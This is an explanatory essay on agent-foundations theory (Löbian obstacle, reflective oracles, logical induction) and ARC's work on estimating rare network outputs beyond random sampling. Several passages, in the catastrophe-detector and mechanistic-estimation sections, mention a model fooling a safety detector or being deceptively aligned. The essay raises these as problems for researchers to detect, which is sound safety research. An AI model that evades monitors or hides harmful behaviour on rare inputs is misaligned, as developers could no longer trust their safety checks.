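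Demski and Garrabrant don't expect a real machine to lose $5 this way, and people have no trouble taking the $10. They think the example shows that nobody can yet say what people are doing when they compare actions they won't take. The answer looks obvious to whoever poses the problem because that person has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can imagine a different agent in its place.

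### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem is also an obstacle when an agent considers a successor that reasons as it does. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in a formal system T, that the new action is at least as good in expectation as the default. A programmer who believes that whatever T proves is true can see why this is safe, because the agent either takes the default action or has a proof that it is doing at least as well.

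Now suppose the suggestion is to become a new version with the same design, which also uses T. To approve it, the agent has to repeat the programmer's argument inside T. It therefore needs T to prove, for each relevant statement φ,

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

If φ is "0 = 1", this is the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as T cannot prove its own consistency. So T could support the argument for every φ only if it were inconsistent, in which case it would prove everything. Löb's theorem blocks the argument for individual statements too, because T can prove the line above only if it already proves φ. The agent would therefore have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default before it could trust its successor's proofs that a particular action is. This problem, called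 the Löbian obstacle, stops the agent from approving even obviously safe changes.

Simply letting the agent trust its successor causes a different failure. Suppose the agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids it because the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from approving the delay.

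Two partial solutions let an agent trust a rewritten version of itself. The first uses a series of increasingly strong formal systems, each able to prove that the one below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself seven times before it runs out of weaker systems to hand over to. The second uses a series in which each system trusts the next one up, which allows unlimited rewrites. However, that trust covers only certain kinds of statement, such as the claim that, for every number of steps, the AI does not destroy the world within that many steps.

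The problem also affects agents other than MIRI's. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

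Probabilistic reasoning offers another way out, because Löb's theorem does not carry over to it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to study when an updateless agent would not want to modify itself. One version of the agent starts by choosing a plan that covers every possible observation. If its payoff depends only on what it does, not on how its code works, it never strictly prefers a plan that includes rewriting itself, because a plan without the rewriting can produce the same behavior. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport find this unsatisfying because a single calculation makes every decision, which leaves no later decision to trust.

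A more realistic version chooses one response at a time, and it can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It wins $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it chooses red too and wins $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such traps are absent. They then prove that the agent does not prefer to modify itself, even though it knows only the rule behind its later choices and not the choices themselves. This is close to what one would want from a theorem about trust, but it also requires the very strong assumption that the agent can judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next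 chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption by allowing an error in that judgment, and finds that the resulting error in the conclusion is no larger. The agent still has to make the error shrink toward zero as it learns.

Some readers doubt that a theory needs to solve this problem. One commenter on Demski's *seeking collaborators* accepted that the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence, but preferred research on systems whose basic learning algorithm stays fixed, because useful properties might be easier to prove for them. Stable goals would not be enough in any case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a self-improving system's true performance can fall while it pursues a proxy for the objective, even if its goals never change.

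### Agents that model one another

The field's most complete success concerns agents that try to learn about each other. Game theorists had long tried to solve the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A solution is a broad class of strategies in which each player assigns some probability to what the others will actually do, and the best response to those beliefs is also in the class. Ordinary programs don't form such a class because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

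A reflective oracle gets around this. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query it, such as whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. Suppose a program asks this about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it, so the oracle answers at random with equal odds. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the borderline case where the rules allow a random answer.

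Such an oracle is not computable, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that one is limit-computable: a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy. Players who hold beliefs over this class and know the game they are repeating approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Players who do not know the game also approach an equilibrium if each one acts on a hypothesis drawn at random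 according to its current probability.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a related existence theorem for a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use that same predictor. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies worlds that an agent can only partly describe. An example is a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff induction, the standard universal predictor, can fail to learn this pattern, though a normalized version learns it. Kusum shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it too. The proof compares this predictor with a second one that follows the rule on the even bits and makes the same predictions as the first on the odd bits. The second predictor's total advantage has a limit that depends on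 the length of the rule, so the first cannot keep missing the pattern forever.

These theorems treat agents as ordinary parts of the world, which AIXI could not do. They also assume that every agent has unlimited computing power and knows all the consequences of its beliefs, so they do not address logical uncertainty. Logical induction addresses that problem by assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

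### Results on choice, time and concepts

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism also starts from partial knowledge, but adds a rule for acting on that knowledge. An agent's hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result over that set. For example, it can know a rule for the even bits and assume nothing about the others. Kosoy and Appel proved that these beliefs can be updated without making the agent reject its earlier plans, which simpler worst-case rules fail to achieve. Efficient learning algorithms for rich sets of hypotheses are still missing.

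Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, addresses agents that face copies or predictors of themselves. Under this theory, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma then cooperate, since neither can defect alone. Yudkowsky and Soares support the theory with such cases rather than a general theorem. To apply the theory, an agent must work out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and the five-and-ten problem shows that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

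Garrabrant's 2021 work on finite factored sets concerns time and cause. He describes a set of possible worlds by independent factors, much as two coin tosses describe four outcomes. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The first toss has only itself in its history, while whether the tosses match has both tosses in its history, so the first toss comes earlier. Garrabrant proved that the histories of two variables share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. Researchers can therefore draw conclusions about order in time from patterns of independence. The original theorem covers only finite sets and does not address how an agent should choose.

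John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds will share a concept. A natural latent is a hidden variable that makes the parts of some data independent and that an observer can recover from any one part. The temperature of a gas comes close, because two distant samples both reveal it and have little else in common. They proved that if a second observer makes the same predictions, any variable it uses to make the parts independent must determine the natural latent. The result gives a reason to expect an AI's concepts to match some human ones, but it does not show that the things people care about are natural latents.

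In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent which reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, and they gave a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's choices. The model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and the goals get longer. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have one. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can fully observe it. The extracted model describes the world rather than what the agent wants.

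Each of these results answers a definite question about agency, but they rest on different assumptions, and nobody has combined them into a single account of an agent smaller than its world.

### Who does the work now

Agent foundations was a small field even before MIRI's team left in mid-2024. One team member estimated that MIRI had averaged about four researchers working publicly on it over roughly a decade. The work now depends on small organizations, fellowships and individual researchers at universities and AI companies. Kusum's result came from a PIBBSS fellowship, under two mentors from AIXI Labs. Wyeth was at the University of Waterloo, and his coauthors worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Median Group.

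Abram Demski now mentors for MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. According to his MATS page, he is at AFFINE and has shifted his focus from perfecting decision theory toward something closer to what happens inside leading AI companies. He models human scientific progress as one reasoner and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

### What would count as a complete theory?

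Researchers do not all want the same theory of agency. According to Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations*, some ask what an ideal agent should do, others which systems count as agents, and others how to design agents that are safe or limited. Answering one of these questions might not help answer the others. Two prominent researchers have disagreed about whether the ability to reason about oneself is central to agency. If it is, the Löbian obstacle is a central problem for the theory, but if the theory should also cover a bacterium swimming toward sugar, the obstacle looks like a special case. One skeptic has suggested that no principled line separates the bacterium from a bubble expanding in boiling water.

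Another critic described a safe agent in one paragraph and asked what was so hard about formalizing it. The agent would learn about the world in an approximately Bayesian way, infer what people want and act cautiously on the result. A researcher answered that the hard part is connecting such a description to reality. Nobody has an algorithm that turns a large body of text into an organized model of the world that an agent can search, or a method for identifying the part of that model that represents what people care about. On this view, a definition of agency would be only part of the solution.

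Altair accepts that the field has no paradigm and that researchers don't yet understand its basic objects. He sees finding formal definitions as the main work, with theorems to come later. A reader defended this approach with the example of Einstein, who noticed something strange about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory. Demands for quick, visible progress might have pushed him toward easier questions. The example shows that a long period of confusion can lead to a theory, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

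Demski and Garrabrant argue that today's concepts of agency must be wrong in some basic way, because they stop making sense when the agent is part of the world. They think developers are unlikely to fix this by default while building more capable systems, and they would not want anyone to build powerful AI with concepts this confused. They acknowledge that evolution produced human brains without any understanding of agency, though by the kind of blind search they hope to avoid. Their closest thing to a criterion of success is to understand an embedded agent as well as they feel they understand AIXI, an agent outside its world. AIXI fits in a single equation, but they do not say what an equation for an embedded agent would have to satisfy.

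## Did agent foundations already solve this problem with logical induction?

ARC's estimator and an agent smaller than its world both have to make numerical estimates about mathematical facts that nobody has worked out, so both research programs need a theory of logical uncertainty. Agent foundations has had one since 2016, when five MIRI researchers published an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and improves those probabilities as it runs.

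*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because a coin toss they didn't see determined the input, and they can resolve this uncertainty by observing the toss. Or they may know everything about the setup but not have done the calculation. For instance, if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, they can resolve their uncertainty only by computing the answer.

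Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about the digit. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In standard logic, any statement implies a true statement, so if the digit is even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even. A reasoner who obeys the rule must then be as sure that the digit is even as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950, but for decades it was unclear what would count as a solution.

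### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Good prices should predict what the prover will publish later.

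A trader is a program that looks at the prices each day and decides how many shares to buy or sell. Its running time on day n may grow only polynomially, for example as n² or n³. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover publishes the theorem, the trader could in principle lose what it has paid so far. After that, every purchase earns a sure profit of 50 cents. The trader has risked a limited sum for an unlimited gain, which Garrabrant and colleagues call exploiting the market.

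To define this exactly, let Tᵢ(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day i, with sales counting as negative. Let W be a possible world, in which W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. After n days, the trader's net worth in that world is the sum, over all days i up to n and all sentences φ, of

Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

The trader exploits the market if this net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days n and all worlds that the prover's list has not ruled out by day n. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

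A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences holds, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either sentence. Opportunities like this disappear only when the prices are consistent with each other.

### How the algorithm meets the criterion

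The algorithm works from a list of all polynomial-time traders. On day n it takes the first n traders and, for each budget of b dollars, makes a copy of each trader with its trades scaled down so that it can never lose more than b dollars. It then merges the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader number k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink fast enough that the merged trader can lose at most $2 in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. The merged trader would then also exploit the market, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.

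The algorithm then sets the day's prices so that the merged trader gains almost nothing. The proof that such prices exist uses an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The rules require orders to change continuously with prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. A computer can get close enough to such prices to limit the gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Over all days that adds up to less than $1, so the merged trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

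Continuity also resolves the paradox in the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". No price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. Because they have to switch gradually, there is a price at which they stop trading, and the inductor's prices for a series of such sentences converge to 50 cents.

### What follows from the criterion

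Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have only two of these: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They proved that ten of the others follow. For example, the price of every sentence settles down in the long run, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.

A logical inductor also recognizes patterns before it can check them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Checking this for input n may require running the program, which could take far longer than n days. Yet for large enough n, the inductor prices the claim about input n close to $1 by day n. If it kept pricing such claims lower, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying them and collecting $1 for each when the program finished. Garrabrant and colleagues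 compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

The digits of π are an example with no pattern to find. Suppose the nth claim is that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the positions of these digits grow so fast that nobody could compute the nth one by day n. If no efficient method can pick out a group of these claims in which sevens are more or less common than one in ten, the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n converges to 10 cents. If the price were repeatedly 8 cents instead, a trader could profit by buying shares that pay 10 cents on average. When the prover reaches a digit, the price of that claim moves to $0 or $1.

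Logical inductors also come to trust their own future beliefs. Write Eₙ(X) for the inductor's expectation of a quantity X on day n. For a later day m, it learns to satisfy

Eₙ(X) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(X)),

so it doesn't expect its estimate to move in a predictable direction. This is nearly the rule that ARC tried to impose on its heuristic estimator in 2024, and for logical inductors it is a theorem. Löb's theorem limits how far a system of proofs can trust itself, but a logical inductor can trust its later probabilities, with exceptions for paradoxical sentences about those very probabilities.

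### Track records and reasons

A heuristic estimator given no arguments about a digit of π should also answer 10%, but only because no argument favors any of the ten possible values. It can give this answer for a single digit, without feedback on earlier guesses. It should also respond to partial information, so an argument that the digit is odd should raise its probability of a 7 to 20%.

A logical inductor takes theorems as input, not heuristic arguments. A heuristic can affect its prices only if some trader on its list happens to use that heuristic and has enough money. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues did not regard logical induction as a solution in 2022. They wrote that such a system would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture after noticing the standard heuristic argument. It would eventually learn to trust such arguments, after seeing them predict well.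 In their view, human mathematicians likewise trust heuristic arguments because these have usually worked, and ARC wants to formalize what makes them work. A neural network trained to predict which statements are true might also become a good heuristic estimator. ARC would then want to understand what the network had learned, which a description of its training would not explain.

A simple sum best shows their distinction between inductive and deductive reasoning. Suppose someone wants to add up 2²⁵⁶ numbers and has no reason to expect any of them to be positive rather than negative, so the default estimate is 0. They then compute a thousand of the numbers, chosen at random, and every one is 7. A purely deductive estimator replaces a thousand zeros with sevens and returns 7,000. An inductive reasoner infers that the rest are probably 7 too and returns about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. The inductive answer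 is surely closer, and Christiano and colleagues accept that realistic reasoning needs both kinds. But the inductive reasoner has learned only that something makes the numbers equal 7, and a deductive argument would have to find what that something is.

They could not define "deductive" formally. Banning randomness doesn't exclude induction, because a program can choose examples by a fixed rule that looks random and still generalize from them. They focused on deduction partly because it looked much simpler than uncertain reasoning as a whole and more likely to follow general principles, but induction is the part that has a definition and an algorithm.

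Learning from results also gives logical induction a defense against cherry-picking that heuristic estimators lack. A trader that kept betting on one-sided evidence, such as only the positive terms of a sum, would lose money whenever the prover settled the sums, and would use up its budget. But this defense depends on the prover settling enough cases, and it may be impossible to settle in time whether a network ever fails on an astronomically large set of inputs.

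### Guarantees and running time

Most theorems about logical inductors describe what happens after enough days, and no general method can compute how many days are enough. Suppose a computable rule gave, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. A computer could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price was ever too low after the day the rule gave. If the sentence was provable, the computer would find a proof. Otherwise the price would settle somewhere below $1, so the computer would find a price that was too low once the margin was small enough. No program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no such rule exists.

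A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if someone replaced its prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers. This is a serious limitation for AI safety. Suppose a network behaves well on every input in an endless list except one. An inductor may price "the network behaves well on this input" close to $1 every time, including the one time it is false. The market loses about a dollar on that error, and the criterion forbids only unlimited losses. ARC wants to predict this kind of failure. An estimator with poor arguments could miss it too, and ARC's 2022 list of properties doesn't guarantee accuracy. But those properties apply to every set of arguments, and not only in the long run.

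Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" but don't give an exact figure, because it depends on details such as the order of the traders. To set prices, the algorithm tries lists of prices one by one until it finds one that works. For 100 sentences priced in whole cents, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible lists. Limiting traders to n² steps, say, would make the algorithm faster but worse at finding patterns. The algorithm also can't direct its computation to the questions that matter for a decision.

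A heuristic estimator is efficient by definition, but the definition covers only the computation needed to weigh arguments, not to find them. A logical inductor also does the search, by running through all possible traders, which is partly why the estimator looks far better. In 2022 ARC also had no satisfactory estimator to compare with a logical inductor.

### What the result says about difficulty

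Agent foundations researchers started with a problem that had no agreed standard of success and produced a definition, an algorithm and proofs less than two years after MIRI published its agenda. This counts against the view that a theory of agency is hopeless because its questions are vague. ARC was in a similar position in 2022, with a list of desirable properties but no single criterion unifying them, and it had not found one by 2024.

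Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a model of ideal reasoning to which scientists could relate practical algorithms, much as Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor relates to methods that combine the forecasts of many experts. They were not trying to explain particular neural networks. If a logical inductor received a network's weights, it could eventually assign good probabilities to claims about the network's outputs. But those probabilities would come from an enormous mixture of traders, and nobody could tell from them which structure in the weights caused the behavior. The theory also leaves a gap on the agency side. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well the theory handles questions about what would follow if a known procedure gave a different output. An agent needs to answer such a question in the five-and-ten problem.

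The problem was solvable partly because researchers could ignore running time and require good behavior only in the long run. Those simplifications are reasonable in a theory of ideal reasoning, but ARC cannot rely on them, because a developer deciding whether to release a network needs an estimate for that particular network in a practical amount of time.

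## Does aiming to beat random sampling make the problem well defined?

A developer can always estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. This sampling requires no theory, works on every network, and becomes more accurate at a known rate as the number of runs grows. ARC had been looking for a general language of heuristic arguments, but in 2025 it made sampling the standard to beat. It now wanted an algorithm that estimates the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

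### Three warning signs

ARC imagines a developer with a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average result over a range of inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. The developer looks for the inputs that make this probability highest and trains the model to lower it. A clever enough model might fool the detector, which is a separate problem. Even with a perfect detector, the developer has to calculate the probability, and sampling is very slow when catastrophes are rare.

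Suppose the detector returns 1 only when an output shows three warning signs at once, and each sign appears on one input in a million. Suppose also that someone has studied the model and the detector and found that the signs occur independently. The probability of all three is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by sampling the detector's output would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Measuring how often each sign appears separately takes about a million runs per sign, or three million in all.

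The estimate depends on the claim that the three signs are independent. If the model tries to cause harm on one input in ten million, and all three signs appear whenever it does, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate. Yet each sign would appear on 1.1 inputs per million instead of 1, and the developer would not detect this increase in a million runs. The developer therefore cannot establish independence from the counts and has to learn about it from how the model and the detector work.

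### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let f be a network's architecture, meaning its design without any particular weights, and let θ be the weights. Given a random string of bits x, the network outputs f(θ, x). Let A be the average output and V its variance, which measures how widely outputs spread around A. Estimating A by averaging N random samples gives an expected squared error of V/N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a smaller ε means more samples, and the expected squared error becomes ε²V. For example, if a network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, V is 1/4. With 10,000 samples, ε is 0.01 and the typical error is half a percentage point.

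In its first version, the principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ there is some advice π, at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that for every ε greater than 0:

- G takes at most a constant number of times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − A)² ≤ ε²V.
- G is mechanistic.

To explain why it believes this, ARC starts with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives a 50% probability that the circuit outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting this gap would take about 10,000 samples. The gap is far too large to be chance over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so it must have a cause. Perhaps some gates share inputs, as in the small circuit from ARC's 2022 paper, in which case the advice can identify the shared inputs.

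Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The only advice is then that the other 90 bits make no difference, and G runs the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for just 512, it counts each of the rest as one half. When the outputs behave like coin tosses, this gives an expected squared error of about 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples. The typical error is half as large, which is only a modest improvement, so the principle is only that G matches sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, because they have more structure.

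For rare catastrophes, matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak guarantee. If the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, an estimate from a million samples has an expected squared error of about 10⁻²⁴. A program that always outputs zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, and it beats sampling until the budget approaches 10¹⁸ runs. A proof of the principle would therefore not be enough for a developer to judge how dangerous a model is. ARC is also relying on the hope that an estimator able to match sampling everywhere would do far better where there is structure to use.

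### Advice that gives away the answer

The first version doesn't work because the advice can contain the answer. If π includes the number 0.49, G can copy it and meet the limits on time and error without using any structure.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions and to fix the advice before anyone knows which one will come up. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the usual random x. In a chess program, c might be a position and x the random choices that decide the rest of the game. Let A(c) and V(c) be the average and variance of the output over x when the context is c. The estimator also receives c, and the new condition is

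E[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − A(c))²] ≤ ε²E[V(c)],

where E is the average over random contexts. The other requirements stay the same. If a context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible answers, and no table of them would fit into advice the size of a network. The advice has to describe something that the answers have in common. A table would still fit if there were only a few contexts, but the principle covers every architecture, including those with far too many.

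The condition averages over contexts because no advice could work for every context. A context might itself be a complicated program, and advice written before that program was chosen could not include an explanation of it.

In 2022, ARC required an estimator to keep giving good answers whatever further arguments anyone added, so one-sided evidence could ruin it. Under the new principle, each network needs only one good piece of advice, and G doesn't have to cope with bad advice or check that the advice is true. ARC defends not checking the advice with the example of someone who tries many random weights and keeps a set whose average output is unusually high by luck. An observer of the search can report that the weights are lucky but has no short way to prove it. If the advice had to be checkable, G would need more time, by a factor equal to the size of the network, and ARC doubts that this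 is feasible. Cherry-picked explanations are still a danger, but whoever supplies the advice now has to avoid them.

The new goal is also broader than it sounds. One possible architecture treats its weights as a computer program and runs that program for up to a million steps. Applied to this architecture, the principle is that a single estimator can work out the average output of any such program, given suitable advice. ARC points out that this estimator would solve every other case too. In 2025, ARC mainly narrowed the test of success and the choice of cases to try first. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper on plain layered networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), suggests studying the broad conjecture on matrix permanents and logical circuits, among other problems. Circuits and permanents had also been test cases for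 ARC's earlier criteria, but an algorithm for either problem now has a definite score to reach.

### Explaining a network during training

Advice is only useful if it can be found, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights. The seed determines every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and the examples used at each step. The principle is now that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which turns the same seed into advice and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm can therefore follow the training and record structure as it forms. The limit on error is the same as before, except that the error is averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

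If explaining a network took as long as training it, the finished system would cost a developer twice as much. ARC considers that a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. The version with contexts alone is the special case in which the training and explaining algorithms both have unlimited computing power, so training can produce the weights that are hardest to explain, and the explaining algorithm can find the most helpful advice.

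*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an account of ARC's thinking, distinguishes three settings: random problems, worst-case problems with the best possible advice, and trained systems whose advice comes from a process with the same compute budget as training. Random problems may need no advice, so they are a natural place to start. Whether ARC has stated its goal clearly is a separate question from whether advice for trained networks exists and can be found within that compute budget.

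### Surprise accounting

ARC has another way to score explanations, called surprise accounting. It measures in bits how surprising a behavior is once someone has explained it, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total is the surprise of the coincidences that the explanation itself relies on, plus whatever surprise is left over.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, that is as surprising as correctly guessing 256 coin tosses, so the total of explanation length and remaining surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, adds one bit of explanation and lowers the total to 107.25. Noting that the NOT gates in the circuit's two halves follow a regular pattern adds 15 more bits and lowers the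 total only to 107.17. The last observation, which adds 7 bits, is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. The two halves therefore always output opposite values, so one of them is always TRUE and so is the output of the final OR gate. The total falls to 23 bits, with no surprise left.

ARC says it fully understands a network when the total surprise of its explanation is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with ten weights that picks the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Researchers calculated this error rate from the weights in a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. Their explanation had 40 bits of surprise: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing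 some pairs of numbers derived from them, and 22 for finding that the numbers in each of two other pairs were equal to within about one part in 2,000. This total plausibly matches the amount of optimization in the training.

ARC generally considers full understanding harder to achieve than matching sampling, and it focuses on matching sampling because accuracy is easier to work with and more relevant to practical uses. It applies both tests to mechanistic estimates, so both still require a definition of "mechanistic".

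### One undefined word

Suppose the advice for a network with n input bits implies that its average output is 0 and is otherwise useless. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but according to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, just as a deductive estimator of a huge sum counts only the sevens it has computed. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation, and the estimator may return 1 only after receiving it.

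According to Michael Winer of ARC, the rule against extrapolating from observed behavior also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 random inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not infer that they are correlated in general. It also may not build a complicated quantity out of the weights and estimate it by averaging 100 samples.

Winer's main example is estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone scores 1,000 randomly chosen numbers and the scores add up to −40. The sampling estimate is −40 divided by 1,000, or −0.04. A mechanistic estimator may start by presuming that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are unrelated. The sample then gives no information about the unscored numbers,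 so their estimated average is zero, and the overall estimate is −40 divided by 2³⁰, or about −0.00000004. If the presumption is right, the true average is probably within about 0.0001 of zero, and the sampling estimate of −0.04 reflects noise. If it is wrong, the mechanistic estimate may be very inaccurate until someone supplies an argument that corrects it.

Choosing the 1,000 numbers at random does not break the rule, so a ban on randomness would not capture what ARC means. Winer also associates being mechanistic with dividing a network into simple pieces that cannot combine to produce deception, though he offers this as a hint, not a definition. Examining one neuron at a time would not detect deception, because the deception would depend on how the neurons interact. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide research without a formal definition.

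Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivially true, since an estimator could match random sampling by ignoring the advice and taking random samples. Nobody could refute the general principle by measuring performance alone, because some algorithm always performs well enough. They would have to show that no mechanistic algorithm does, which requires a definition of "mechanistic". *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. That definition would be circular until someone defined "mechanistic" in the principle itself.

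The gap matters less for particular problems, because researchers can usually agree on whether a specific algorithm extrapolates from samples, and they can measure its speed and error. Two groups can compare their algorithms on the same networks and check whether a new method reaches the target score. Agent foundations has individual theorems but no comparable score for progress toward a theory of agency. ARC's goal is better defined in this respect, though its central conjecture is still partly informal.

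### Better ways of sampling

One reader of ARC's 2025 post objected that averaging over random inputs is only the simplest kind of sampling. Importance sampling, for example, takes more samples where a rare event is likely and then corrects for the oversampling. The reader suggested that ARC's methods might help choose where to sample.

The post's author replied that a mechanistic estimator should beat these methods too, because it can use the same structure in the network that they use to improve on simple sampling. The author argued that this almost follows from the principle. Any sophisticated sampling method whose estimates are right on average can be treated as a new network, with the method's coin tosses as its random input and the method's estimate as its output. The principle with ε = 1 then implies that there is a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of the method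 and has an expected squared error no larger than the method's. The argument is not quite complete, because each new method counts as a new architecture and might need its own estimator.

The reader was not fully persuaded, and replied that the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not a method also samples. This seems right if efficiency is the only concern. In the example of three warning signs, the large gain in efficiency comes from knowing that the signs are independent, and the developer still measures each sign by sampling. By ARC's later standard, that estimate isn't mechanistic. Deceptive alignment is a better reason to exclude sampling, because choosing test inputs more cleverly would not rule it out.

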